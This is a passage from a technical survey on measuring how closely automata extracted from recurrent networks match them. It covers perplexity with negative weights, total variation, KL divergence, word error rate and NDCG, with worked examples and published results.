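(Their tables omit problem 39.) These are good results on most problems, and Ayache and colleagues call the closeness of the two models remarkable. On 23 problems the automaton scored slightly better on the competition strings than the network it came from. The figures make the results look somewhat better than they are, because they come from the best setting for each problem, chosen on the same strings.

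They also tried two real datasets, one of English verbs spelled letter by letter and one of fuel consumption in trucks. On the truck data, they call a perplexity of 1.35 acceptable when the network's is 1.25. From their plots for these datasets and two of the synthetic problems, they conclude that about 25 states are nearly enough.

### What negative values do to the score

Many of these automata gave negative values to some test strings. Before taking logarithms, Ayache and colleagues replaced each negative value with 10^-30. Each replaced string adds almost 100 bits, multiplied by the string's weight, to the cross-entropy. If strings with 1% of the total weight have negative values, the replacement adds about 1 bit and halves the ratio.

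The poor results on problems 9 and 18 may therefore be due to the replacement value as much as to the automata. The ratio of 0.37 on problem 9 corresponds to 1.44 bits, and negative values on strings with about 1.5% of the weight could cause it. If that is the cause, replacing those values with 10^-15 would have given a ratio of about 0.6. The automaton did give negative values to 24.6% of the test strings, but the published figures do not include the weight of these strings.

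Li and colleagues instead take the absolute value of negative values, which penalizes them much less than substituting 10^-30. The noisy copy of P, which gives negative values to long strings of odd length, gives the string of 23 letters the value −1.9 · 10^-8, while the true probability is 6.0 · 10^-8. The penalty on this string is 1.6 bits with the absolute value and 76 bits with 10^-30. Absurdly, though, taking absolute values means that an automaton that gives a string −0.1 scores better on it than one that gives it −0.001.

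Li and colleagues used this score to compare ordinary WFAs with versions that replace some of the linear steps with neural networks. On the English verbs, the logarithm of the score was 21.4 for the ordinary WFA and between 12.3 and 13.8 for the three nonlinear versions. The version with the best score was the worst of the four models at guessing the next letter, with 88% of its guesses wrong. None of the scores is good, since giving all 750 test strings the same probability would have produced a logarithm of at most 9.6.

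### Problem 34

Problem 34 has the highest share of negative values. On the competition strings, the automaton gave negative values to 41% of the strings, yet its perplexity ratio was 0.999, which suggests an almost perfect copy. NDCG5 measures how well the automaton ranks the five most likely next symbols, and 1 is perfect. The best NDCG5 that Ayache and colleagues found for this problem in any setting was only 0.57, which suggests a poor copy.

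They defend replacing negative values with 10^-30 by pointing to the truck data, where more than 40% of the values were negative at high ranks but the perplexity stayed close to the network's. If the network gave any of these strings a substantial probability, they argue, the replacement would have made the perplexity much worse. They conclude that the strings must be very unlikely and that the automaton is right to give them a probability of practically 0.

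The first step of this argument is sound and also applies to problem 34. On the network's own strings, the ratio for that problem was 0.976, a loss of only 0.035 bits. With the probabilities rescaled as in PAutomaC, the strings with negative values had less than 0.1% of the total weight.

Strings that are individually unlikely can be very likely as a group, so the conclusion does not follow. On problem 34, the automaton gave negative values to 37.4% of the strings that Ayache and colleagues sampled from the network. Unless they removed many duplicates from the sample, the network generates such a string more than a third of the time. An automaton that gives all of them a probability of 0 is a poor approximation of the network.

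The score hides this because it weights sampled strings by their probabilities again. A string with probability 10^-8 then has almost no weight compared with one with probability 10^-2, even if the sample contains hundreds of such low-probability strings. With equal weights, the negative values alone would contribute 0.374 · 99.7 = 37 bits, for a perplexity above 10^11. That number would depend mostly on the choice of 10^-30, but it would make the failure obvious.

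By contrast, the defence works for the noisy copy of P, because the strings to which the copy gives negative values have a combined probability of only 8 · 10^-8 under P.

NDCG5 gives every prefix in the evaluation set the same weight, so it reflects the automaton's errors on rare strings. Across the problems, it is closely related to the share of negative values, while the perplexity ratio is not. On the competition strings:

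| Share of negative values | Problems | Perplexity ratio | Best NDCG5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 9 | 1.00 to 1.01 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Above 35% | 5 | 0.93 to 1.05 | 0.44 to 0.61 |

The relationship has exceptions, such as problem 20, which has 30% negative values but an NDCG5 of 0.91. The two scores for a problem also usually come from automata with different settings. Still, the pattern casts doubt on the earlier finding that the automata for problems 11, 21 and 34 were good copies of poorly trained networks. All three have more than 35% negative values and an NDCG5 of at most 0.61. The automata match the networks on the most frequent strings but rank next symbols badly on other strings.

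A better procedure is to sample strings from the network, keep the duplicates and weight each string equally. One should also report the share of strings with zero or negative values separately, because no replacement value turns that share into a meaningful number of bits.

### The journal version

Eyraud and Ayache (2021), in *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach*, repeated the work on a larger scale. They added 14 datasets from SPiCe, a next-symbol prediction competition, used larger networks, and built the automata from up to 3,000 prefixes and suffixes. Instead of perplexity, they now report NDCG5 and the share of prefixes after which the network and the automaton have different most likely next symbols. Neither measure requires replacing negative values.

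The most useful change was to take the prefixes and suffixes from strings sampled from the network instead of from random strings. On the PAutomaC test strings, this raised the average NDCG5 from 0.85 to 0.92 and lowered the average disagreement rate from 33% to 25%.

They also compared the automata with n-gram models trained on the network's output. On most PAutomaC problems the WFAs were slightly better, but on a few they were much worse. The table shows NDCG5 on the competition strings for some of the problems that caused trouble in 2018:

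| Problem | WFA, 2018 | WFA, 2021 | n-gram model, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.79 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| 18 | 0.60 | 0.999 | 0.987 |
| 47 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 21 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 34 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

The networks were new, so the two WFA columns do not measure the same imitation task. Problems 9 and 18, which had by far the worst perplexity ratios in 2018, were still easy to fix, but problem 34, which had a ratio of 0.999, was not. On that problem, the new WFA disagreed with the new network about the most likely next symbol after 79% of prefixes, while the n-gram model disagreed with it after 40%.

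An n-gram model is a deterministic automaton, so automata that rank next symbols fairly well do exist for problems 21 and 34, but spectral learning did not find them. Eyraud and Ayache suspect that the table of prefixes and suffixes was still too small for the hardest problems, which had large alphabets and many states.

On the SPiCe data, which include natural language and software, the WFAs did worse. Their best NDCG5 on test strings ranged from 0.28 to 0.90, and Eyraud and Ayache report that n-gram models were clearly better overall. (The n-gram scores in their SPiCe table are copies of those for the first 14 PAutomaC problems, so the table does not show by how much.)

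Eyraud and Ayache also examined the singular values of the networks' Hankel matrices, whose entries are the probabilities of whole strings. A few singular values were large and the rest were tiny. On the PAutomaC problems, the number of large values ranged from 4 to 34 and was often close to the number of states in the target machine. A WFA needs as many states as the matrix has nonzero singular values, so they conclude that the trained networks behave almost like finite-state machines.

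This conclusion probably holds better for frequent strings than for rare ones. Frequent strings have the largest entries in the matrix, so they have the most influence on its large singular values. The network for problem 34 had only 15 large singular values, yet none of the WFAs tested, whatever their size, ranked its next symbols well.

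## Total variation and other differences between probabilities

The total variation distance (TV) between two string distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of strings:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(W) − Q(W)|,

where W ranges over all sets of strings. The set of all strings with P(w) ≥ Q(w) attains this maximum, as Kiefer (2018), in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models*, notes. P(W) − Q(W) is the sum of the differences P(w) − Q(w) over the strings in W, so it is largest when W contains every string with a positive difference and none with a negative one. Since both distributions sum to 1, the positive and the negative differences have the same total size. TV is therefore also half the sum of |P(w) − Q(w)| over all strings.

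For the two one-letter models, P gives a higher probability than Q only to the empty string and to a. The differences are 1/6 and 1/36, so TV is 7/36, or about 0.194. This is also the difference between the probability that P generates one of these two strings, 3/4, and the probability that Q does, 5/9.

The maximum difference compares the strings one at a time. For P and Q it is 1/6, from the empty string, which is close to the TV. It can be far smaller if the probability is spread over many strings. Suppose one model chooses uniformly among the strings of twenty letters a and b that begin with a, and another among those that begin with b. Their TV is 1, but no string's probability differs by more than two in a million. (The L2 distance, which is based on squared differences, is easier to compute for automata but has the same weakness.)

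TV determines how well an observer can tell two models apart from a single string. Suppose someone picks P or Q by a fair coin flip, draws a string from it and asks an observer which model it was. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) recall in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that the best possible observer is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. For P and Q, the best rule is to answer P for the empty string or the string a, and Q for anything longer, which is right 60% of the time.

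TV also bounds the error from checking a property on one model instead of the other, which Kiefer notes is useful for verification. If the TV between an automaton and a network is 0.01, their probabilities of generating a string with an unclosed bracket, or with any other property, differ by at most 0.01.

TV can be large even when the perplexity ratio is close to 1. On problem 34 of the previous section, the ratio on the network's own strings was 0.976. If that sample is representative, the strings with negative values have a total probability of about 0.37 under the network and 0 under the automaton, so the TV is at least about 0.37.

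TV does not use a logarithm, so negative values do not have to be replaced. But its two formulas can disagree if an automaton's values do not sum to 1. For the noisy copy of P, whose values sum to about 1.006, half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.0125, while the largest difference on any set of strings is 0.0156.

Unlike KL divergence, TV is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. For the third one-letter model R, which continues with probability 4/5, TV(P, R) is 0.390. This is slightly less than the sum of TV(P, Q), which is 0.194, and TV(Q, R), which is 0.216. The TV between a target machine and an extracted automaton is therefore at most the TV between the target and the network plus the TV between the network and the automaton.

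### Total variation and KL divergence

Pinsker's inequality bounds TV by KL divergence:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P||Q)/2),

with the KL divergence in natural logarithms. (To convert from bits, multiply by 0.693.) For the one-letter models, KL(P||Q) is 0.170 bits, or 0.118 in natural units, and the bound is 0.243. The actual TV of 0.194 is not far below. KL(Q||P) gives a valid but weaker bound of 0.291. Once the divergence exceeds 2.9 bits the bound is above 1 and no longer useful.

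A small TV does not guarantee a small KL divergence. A set of strings with tiny probability can add at most that probability to the TV, but the logarithm of the ratio on those strings can be arbitrarily large. The automaton with 21 states that copies P up to twenty letters has an infinite KL(P||automaton), but its TV from P is 2^−21. Requiring all probabilities to be positive does not bound the divergence either. If a string has probability 0.01 under one model and 2^−1000 under the other, it adds less than 0.01 to the TV and 9.9 bits to the divergence.

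Price and colleagues see this as an advantage of TV. If one service samples from a model's 20 most likely tokens and another from its 30 most likely, or if one censors swear words, the KL divergence can be infinite even though the outputs are mostly the same.

TV also gives a different closest automaton. In the earlier example, the reference almost always generates aa or bb, but the automaton has to choose its two letters independently. Forward KL is smallest when the automaton chooses a with probability 0.5, reverse KL when that probability is about 0.98, and TV when it is 0.7. At 0.7, the automaton generates aa with the right probability, 0.49, but bb with only 0.09, and it produces ab or ba 42% of the time. Its TV is 0.40, compared with 0.48 for the automaton closest under forward KL and 0.49 for the one closest under reverse KL.

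Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, ran a similar experiment with continuous distributions. They fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of a large one and a small one. Minimising KL divergence stretched the curve over both, with much of its mass in the gap between them, while minimising TV placed it on the large one. They attribute the difference to how the gradients weight each sample. KL training weights a sample by one divided by the model's probability for it, so a sample to which the model gives almost no probability can dominate an update. TV training weights it by one divided by the true probability, or by 0 when the model's probability exceeds the true one.

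Ji and colleagues want this behaviour because rare training samples are often errors, such as summaries with invented facts. That reason does not apply to an automaton extracted from a network, because the network's rare strings are part of the distribution the automaton is meant to match. A low TV does not show how well the automaton models them.

### From next tokens to strings

The KL divergence over strings is exactly a weighted sum of next-token divergences. For TV there is only an inequality:

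TV(P, Q) ≤ Σ π(u) · TV(P(·|u), Q(·|u)),

where the sum runs over all prefixes u, and π(u) is the prefix probability of u under P.

One can prove this with a coupling argument, which uses another interpretation of TV. If two people each draw from one of two distributions, and they coordinate their draws without changing either distribution, the highest probability that they agree is 1 − TV.

We can generate a string from P and a string from Q together, token by token, so that after a shared prefix u they get the same next token with probability 1 − TV(P(·|u), Q(·|u)). The probability that they first differ right after u is at most π(u) times the next-token TV, because P must first produce u. The string TV is at most the probability that the two strings differ, which is at most the sum of these bounds over all prefixes.

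In the one-letter example, the next-token TV is 1/6 after every prefix, and generating a string from P takes two decisions on average, so the bound is 1/3. With Q's prefix probabilities, the bound is 1/2, since generating a string from Q takes three decisions on average. Both bounds are well above the true value of 0.194 because they add up next-token differences that partly cancel in a string's probability. For example, Q gives each letter of aaa a higher probability than P does, but gives the end symbol a lower one.

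*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) gives a different proof for strings of fixed length n. It replaces one model with the other, one position at a time, which produces a sequence of hybrid models. Neighbouring hybrids differ only in which model generates the token at one position, and the TV between them is exactly the average next-token TV at that position. By the triangle inequality, the string TV is at most the sum of these averages, so it is at most nε if the next-token TV never exceeds ε. The paper uses this to bound the error of an approximate method for generating text that an automaton accepts.

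The inequality is tight for P and the 21-state automaton because they differ after only one prefix that the automaton can reach, a^20. The next-token TV after that prefix is 1/2, and the prefix has probability 2^−20. Their product, 2^−21, equals the string TV.

### How differences accumulate

Small next-token differences can accumulate until the string distributions barely overlap. For example, suppose two models each generate exactly n tokens, choosing a or b independently at each step. If one chooses a with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.6, the next-token TV is 0.1.

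The Hellinger affinity gives a lower bound on the string TV. It is the sum of √(P(w)Q(w)) over all strings, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that have no string in common. The smaller of two numbers is never larger than the square root of their product, so the affinity is at least the sum of min(P(w), Q(w)). That sum equals 1 − TV, and therefore

TV(P, Q) ≥ 1 − affinity.

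When tokens are independent, the affinity between two string distributions is the product of the affinities per token. If a token has two possible values, with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) under one model and (0.6, 0.4) under the other, its affinity is √(0.5 · 0.6) + √(0.5 · 0.4) = 0.99494. For 1,000 tokens the affinity is 0.99494^1000, or about 0.006. The TV is at least 1 minus the affinity, so it is above 0.99.

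The table compares this lower bound with the two upper bounds and with the actual TV, which one can calculate from binomial probabilities. (The best test for telling the models apart is whether more than 55% of the letters are a.)

| Tokens | TV | Lower bound (affinity) | Upper bound (Pinsker) | Upper bound (coupling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.101 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 1 |
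| 100 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 1.01 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 3.2 | 100 |

The coupling bound grows in proportion to the length. The Pinsker bound grows only with the square root of the length, because it is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, which grows in proportion to the length. In this example, the square root describes the early growth of the TV much better.

In other cases, the string TV grows in proportion to the length at first. Suppose two models generate a at each step, except that the first generates b with probability 1/1000 and the second generates c with the same probability. After a b or c, both generate only a. The next-token TV is 0.001 until the b or c appears, and 0 afterwards. Over 1,000 tokens, 63% of the first model's strings contain a b, which the second model never generates, so the string TV is 0.63. Price and colleagues use a similar construction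 in one of their proofs.

Two memoryless models that choose a with probabilities 0.5 and 0.501 also have a next-token TV of 0.001, but by Pinsker's inequality their string TV over 1,000 tokens is at most 0.032. Averaging next-token distances over all positions ranks the two pairs in the opposite order from string TV, because the average is 0.0006 for the models that write b or c and 0.001 for the memoryless ones.

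### Long texts

Price and colleagues measured string TV between two programs that run language models, vLLM and SGLang. Both ran a small transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, with the same weights, and sampled from its 20 most likely tokens. The programs do the same computation but round slightly differently. On 500-token continuations of a prompt asking for a story, the TV was 0.586, so an ideal observer who saw one continuation could correctly identify the program 79% of the time.

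About half of this distance (0.29) comes from strings with a token that one program excluded from its top 20. On these strings the KL divergence is infinite. The rest comes from small differences in probability. On tokens that both programs allowed, the difference in log-probability had a standard deviation of 0.051, or about 5% of the probability.

A rough calculation shows that this is enough. If 500 such differences are independent, their sum is a log-ratio with a standard deviation of 0.051 · √500 = 1.14. If the log-ratio is normally distributed with standard deviation s, TV is 2Φ(s/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives a TV of 0.43, close to the measured average of 0.42 per string for the 71% of strings without an excluded token, which contribute 0.296 to the measured distance.

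The result also depends heavily on the measurement conditions:

| Condition | TV at 500 tokens |
|---|---|
| Story prompt, top 5 tokens | 0.86 |
| Story prompt, top 20 tokens | 0.59 |
| Story prompt, top 100 tokens | 0.45 |
| Coding prompt, top 20 tokens | 0.37 |

The estimate fell from 0.586 to 0.363 or 0.423 when the only change was how the programs batched the strings to compute their probabilities. In a separate run with longer texts, the estimate rose from 0.54 at 500 tokens to 0.68 at 2,000, although part of that distance came from SGLang using different batch sizes for sampling and scoring.

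If two copies of the same network can be this far apart, string TV is too strict a test of whether an automaton is a fair substitute for a network on long texts, because almost any small automaton would score close to 1. Near 1, TV also stops distinguishing bad approximations from much worse ones. Over 1,000 tokens, a memoryless model that generates a with probability 0.5 has a TV of almost exactly 1 from models that generate it with probability 0.6 or 0.9. The corresponding KL divergences are 29 and 737 bits.

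Averages of next-token distances are easy to interpret at any string length, but an average doesn't by itself limit how much the two models' probabilities for a set of strings can differ. An automaton with an average next-token TV of 0.001 from the network might generate strings nearly indistinguishable from the network's, or most of its strings might contain a symbol that the network never uses.

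It seems best to report string TV at a stated, moderate length, together with the KL divergence per token. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* also uses TV for its fixed-length comparison. The problem hardly arises for automata that generate short strings, like P and Q.

### Maximum difference under the name of total variation

Weiss and colleagues aim for a PDFA whose next-token distributions have a low "total variation distance" from the network's, which they define as the largest difference in probability for any single next symbol. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine call the same quantity "variation distance" in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024). It equals the standard total variation distance when there are only two or three possible symbols, but it can be much smaller with larger alphabets.

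The extraction algorithm of Weiss and colleagues uses this distance to decide which prefixes can share a state. Since a network can have unboundedly many next-token distributions, they choose a tolerance t and call two distributions t-equal if no symbol's probability differs by more than t. Two prefixes can share a state if their next-token distributions are t-equal and remain so after each continuation the algorithm has checked. The state's next-token distribution is the average of its prefixes' distributions, weighted by prefix probability. The same kind of average minimises KL divergence when the structure is fixed.

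Grouping prefixes into states is difficult because t-equality is not transitive. With t = 0.1, probabilities of 0.40 and 0.48 are t-equal, and so are 0.48 and 0.56, but 0.40 and 0.56 are not. The prefix with the middle probability could share a state with either of the others, but all three cannot share one. Weiss and colleagues first group the prefixes roughly, then split the groups until every pair within a group is t-equal and each symbol leads from any given group to only one group.

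Carrasco and colleagues object that the resulting groups are not unique and can depend on arbitrary choices. They prefer transitive relations such as quantisation, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and treats two distributions as equal if, for every symbol, both probabilities fall into the same interval. With ten intervals, distributions in the same class differ by at most 0.1 on any symbol. Weiss and colleagues had considered quantisation and thought it might be too aggressive at the edges of the intervals. For example, it separates 0.399 from 0.401 but keeps 0.301 and 0.399 together.

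Applying a tolerance t to two prefixes of one model is also different from applying it to two models. Carrasco and colleagues give an example with a single letter and t = 0.15. One model always continues with probability 0.5, like P. The other continues with probability 0.4 after some prefixes and 0.6 after the rest, in a pattern that never repeats. The two models are t-equal after every prefix, so a one-state automaton is an acceptable copy of the second model. But 0.4 and 0.6 are not t-equal, so with a suitable pattern the second model has infinitely many prefixes of which no two can share a state.

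### What a tolerance guarantees

If an extracted automaton is t-equal to the network after every prefix, their probabilities for each next symbol differ by at most t. The TV between their next-token distributions is half the sum of these absolute differences, so it is at most nt/2, where n is the number of possible symbols, including the end symbol.

For an alphabet of 20 letters and t = 0.1, the bound is 21 · 0.1/2 = 1.05, which is no restriction because TV never exceeds 1. Two next-token distributions can be t-equal even if no token has positive probability under both. For example, if one is uniform over ten of the letters and the other is uniform over the remaining ten, every letter's probability differs by exactly 0.1 and the TV is 1.

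Weiss and colleagues applied their algorithm to an LSTM trained on problem 1 of the SPiCe competition, which has a 20-letter alphabet. With the tolerance t set to 0.1, the algorithm accepted an automaton with a single state. It had compared the automaton with the network on every prefix of up to 500 sampled strings and found no symbol whose probability differed by more than 0.1.

This automaton's predictions don't depend on the prefix, so its most likely symbol is always the same. Its word error rate, the share of predictions on which its most likely symbol differs from the network's, was 0.376. The most likely symbols can differ this often because a tolerance of 0.1 is large compared with typical probabilities in an alphabet of this size. If the automaton gives two symbols probabilities of 0.20 and 0.15 and the network gives them 0.15 and 0.20, the models rank the symbols in opposite orders,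 but their probabilities for each symbol differ by only 0.05.

With t = 0.05, the algorithm produced an automaton with 152 states and a word error rate of 0.093. Weiss and colleagues stopped this run before it found one that passed the comparison. They had also removed the thresholds that made the algorithm skip unlikely prefixes and continuations, so the smaller tolerance may not account for the whole improvement. They suggest starting with a large tolerance and reducing it if the algorithm accepts an automaton too quickly.

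In their first experiments, they set t to one divided by the number of letters. This keeps the bound on the next-token TV at about one half for any alphabet, which is still weak. For the Qwen vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, the bound is below 1 only if t is less than about 0.000013.

Even for a small alphabet, a tolerance on next-token probabilities guarantees little about whole strings. With two letters and an end symbol, t-equality with t = 0.1 limits the next-token TV to 0.1. By the coupling bound, the string TV is at most 0.1 times the average number of decisions. This gives no guarantee once strings average ten decisions, because TV never exceeds 1.

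This algorithm has access to the full next-token distributions, so it can compute TV as easily as the maximum difference. Using TV for the tolerance would prevent the algorithm from merging prefixes whose next-token distributions have no symbol in common, though the relation would still not be transitive.

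## Word error rate and NDCG

Word error rate and NDCG compare how two models rank the possible next tokens. Word error rate depends only on each model's first choice, and NDCG on its first k choices. Neither depends on how much probability the model under test gives to its choices. Researchers who extract WFAs from networks use these metrics because they still work when some of the automaton's values are negative.

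### Word error rate

The word error rate (WER) between two language models is the share of prefixes after which their most likely next tokens differ. Weiss and colleagues take the prefixes from strings sampled from the network, so each prefix counts in proportion to its prefix probability under the network, as in the chain rule for KL divergence.

In speech recognition, word error rate instead compares a transcript with the correct text. *End-to-end Jordanian dialect speech-to-text self-supervised learning framework* (2026) gives the usual formula, (S + D + I)/N. Here S, D and I are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted when turning one text into the other with the fewest edits, and N is the number of words in the correct text. This rate can exceed 1. For example, a transcript that adds four words to a three-word sentence has a rate of 4/3. The WER between two language models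 never exceeds 1, and it involves no alignment because both models always predict from the same prefix.

In the one-letter models Q and R, another a is more likely than stopping, so the WER between them is 0, although their TV is 0.216. The WER between P and Q depends on how ties are broken, because P gives a and the end symbol a probability of 1/2 each. It is 0 if ties go to a and 1 if they go to the end symbol. Carrasco and colleagues break ties with a fixed order of the symbols. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, divides the number of tokens that are most likely under both models by the number that are most likely under at least one, which gives P and Q an agreement of 1/2. Exact ties are rare in trained networks, but near-ties have much the same effect, because a tiny error can change which token is most likely.

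Carrasco and colleagues also define a version of WER as the share of one model's r most likely symbols that are missing from the other model's top r. Setting r = 1 gives the ordinary WER.

Some researchers, including Li and colleagues, calculate WER by comparing a model's first choice with the next symbol in a test string instead of with another model's first choice. The two kinds of WER are not comparable. If the true next-symbol probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a perfect model has a WER of 0 against the true model but mispredicts about half of the symbols in a test string.

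### NDCG

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives partial credit for a wrong first choice and also scores the choices after it. Let a₁, …, a_k be the k most likely next tokens after a prefix u under the model being tested, and b₁, …, b_k the k most likely under the reference model B. Then

NDCG_k = Σ P_B(a_n|u)/log₂(n + 1) ÷ Σ P_B(b_n|u)/log₂(n + 1),

where both sums run from n = 1 to k. The final score is the average over all prefixes. The gains, which are the probabilities in both sums, come from the reference model. The tested model contributes only an order. The logarithm is a discount that makes the first places count most, with factors of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39 for the first five.

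If the reference distribution gives a, b and c the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the correct order has a DCG of 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.63 + 0.2 · 0.50 = 0.789. A model that ranks b before a has a DCG of 0.715, so its NDCG₃ is 0.906. The reversed order c, b, a has the lowest possible NDCG₃, 0.81. This minimum depends on the reference distribution, so a score of 0.8 may be good on one problem and the worst possible on another.

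NDCG is best known for scoring the ranking of web search results. Weiss and colleagues took it from SPiCe, a competition held from March to July 2016. *Results of the Sequence PredIction ChallengE (SPiCe)* (Balle, Eyraud and colleagues, 2016) describes its 15 problems, of which 4 were synthetic, 4 partly synthetic and 7 real, with data ranging from English verbs to protein sequences. After each test prefix, participants had to rank the five symbols most likely to come next. According to SPiCe's *Sequence PredIction ChallengE*, the end symbol was one of the candidates, and a symbol listed twice counted only in its first place. The organisers released each prefix only after receiving the ranking for the one before, to keep participants from fitting their models to the test set.

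For synthetic data, the organisers knew the true next-symbol probabilities and used them as gains. For real data, they knew only which symbol came next, so they gave that symbol a gain of 1 and all others 0. The score is then 1/log₂(j + 1) if the participant ranked that symbol jth, and 0 if it was not on the list.

Even a perfect model would therefore not score 1 on real data. If the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the correct order earns 1, 0.63 or 0.50, depending on which symbol comes next, and averages 0.789. Chihiro Shibata's team won the competition with a total of 10.45 out of 15, or 0.70 per problem. This total doesn't show how close the team came to the best achievable score, because nobody knows what that score is for the seven real datasets.

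### Perfect scores for different models

One model might give a, b and the end symbol probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 after every prefix, while another gives them 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. Both rank the symbols in the same order, so WER is 0 and NDCG is 1. But the next-token TV is 0.4, and the KL divergence from the first model to the second is 0.74 bits per decision, or 3.7 bits per string. The first model's strings have four letters on average, and the second's have 24.

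More generally, neither score changes if one adjusts the sampling temperature of the tested model, which sharpens or flattens its predictions without reordering them.

The scores can also be bad for models that are nearly identical. If one model gives a, b and c the probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 after every prefix, and another gives them 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, their first choices always differ and WER is 1. Their next-token TV is only 0.01, and their KL divergence is 0.0004 bits. NDCG is more sensible here. With ties broken alphabetically, the second model ranks b first and a second, so

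NDCG₂ = (0.33 + 0.34 · 0.631)/(0.34 + 0.33 · 0.631) = 0.993.

With the opposite tie-break, the second model ranks c second and NDCG₂ is 0.982. This is the lowest possible score for this reference, so NDCG₂ is high whatever the second model predicts.

| Next-token distributions | WER | NDCG₂ | TV | KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.74 |
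| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 1 | 0.993 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

Neither score is a distance between distributions, because a distance is 0 only if the distributions are the same, and two different distributions can get a perfect score. Carrasco and colleagues prove that their WER for the first r choices is 0 after a prefix exactly when the two models have the same r most likely symbols, in any order. For the second pair in the table and r = 2, it is 0 because both models' top two symbols are a and b.

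They prove a similar result for a variant of NDCG whose gains come from the reference's ranks instead of its probabilities. This variant gives a perfect score exactly when the first r places match in order. It also penalizes errors on near-ties more, giving the second pair 0.86 instead of 0.993.

NDCG is not symmetric either. If the reference is (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) and the tested model is (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), NDCG₂ is 0.67, because the tested model ranks b before a, which is a serious mistake for this reference. With the roles swapped, NDCG₂ is 0.993. Carrasco and colleagues average the two directions to get a symmetric measure.

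### Negative weights

Weiss and colleagues explain that they did not use perplexity because spectral learning can return automata that are not probabilistic. Ranking next symbols requires only a number for each symbol, and negative numbers rank last.

The ranking of next symbols can still depend on whether one normalizes their values. To get next-symbol probabilities, one divides each value by the total value of all strings that begin with the prefix. If a WFA gives the prefix a negative total, this division reverses the ranking.

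This happens with the noisy copy of P. After 29 letters, its total for strings that continue with another a is 2.3 · 10^-9 and its value for stopping is −2.8 · 10^-9, so a ranks first. Dividing both by the total for the prefix, −4.4 · 10^-10, gives "probabilities" of −5.25 for a and 6.25 for stopping. These sum to 1, but stopping now ranks first. Ayache and colleagues rank by the undivided values, which seems the better choice. P generates strings this long less than once in 500 million times, but automata that give negative values to a third of the test strings may have the same problem on ordinary prefixes.

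### Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's experiments

In 2019, Weiss and colleagues used both scores to test their method for extracting PDFAs. They trained ten two-layer LSTMs on SPiCe problems and ten on strings from small automata they specified themselves. The networks had 20 to 100 hidden units, which is tiny by current standards.

They compared each PDFA with three other models of the same network: a WFA from spectral learning, as in the work of Ayache and colleagues; an n-gram model with n up to 6; and a PDFA learned by ALERGIA, a 1994 method that builds the automaton from sampled strings by merging states with similar estimated distributions. On the SPiCe problems, ALERGIA and the n-gram models learned from five million strings generated by the network. The method being tested queried the network directly, but for at most about 5,000 prefixes.

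Weiss and colleagues calculated WER from all predictions on 2,000 strings sampled from the network, and NDCG from 2,000 prefixes of such strings. For the spectral and n-gram models they tried many sizes and reported the best result for each score separately, which gives these two methods a small advantage. The table shows WER followed by NDCG₅:

| SPiCe problem | PDFA | Spectral WFA | n-gram | ALERGIA |
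|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synthetic) | 0.084 / 0.987 | 0.053 / 0.996 | 0.096 / 0.991 | 0.353 / 0.961 |
| 1 (synthetic) | 0.093 / 0.971 | 0.319 / 0.909 | 0.337 / 0.897 | 0.376 / 0.892 |
| 2 (synthetic) | 0.080 / 0.972 | 0.263 / 0.893 | 0.278 / 0.894 | 0.419 / 0.844 |
| 3 (synthetic) | 0.327 / 0.928 | 0.466 / 0.843 | 0.460 / 0.847 | 0.679 / 0.790 |
| 4 (English verbs) | 0.301 / 0.829 | 0.453 / 0.727 | 0.099 / 0.968 | 0.639 / 0.646 |
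| 6 (software) | 0.593 / 0.644 | 0.705 / 0.535 | 0.285 / 0.888 | 0.687 / 0.538 |
| 7 (proteins) | 0.626 / 0.642 | 0.801 / 0.472 | 0.441 / 0.812 | 0.735 / 0.569 |
| 9 (software) | 0.503 / 0.721 | 0.303 / 0.877 | 0.123 / 0.961 | 0.501 / 0.739 |
| 10 (proteins) | 0.651 / 0.593 | 0.845 / 0.400 | 0.348 / 0.845 | 0.810 / 0.510 |
| 14 (automaton imitating English verbs) | 0.442 / 0.716 | 0.531 / 0.653 | 0.079 / 0.977 | 0.641 / 0.611 |

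The PDFA was best on problems 1 to 3, and the n-gram model was far better than everything else from problem 4 on. On the English verbs, for example, the n-gram model's predictions differed from the network's about 10% of the time, and the PDFA's differed about 30% of the time.

The sizes of the PDFAs may explain this. On problems 1 to 3 they have between 152 and 962 states. On the other seven problems they have between 4,987 and 5,000, almost exactly the limit on the number of prefixes. On those seven problems the algorithm therefore merged hardly any prefixes, and the PDFA was little more than a list of common prefixes with the network's prediction for each. The n-gram models could be much larger. The one with the best WER on the English verbs distinguishes 186,601 contexts.

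Problem 14 shows that this isn't a limitation of PDFAs in general. Its training data came from a deterministic automaton that ALERGIA had learned from the English verbs, so a PDFA can match the source exactly. The n-gram model, itself a deterministic automaton, had a WER of 0.079, close to the network's, while the extracted PDFA had 0.442.

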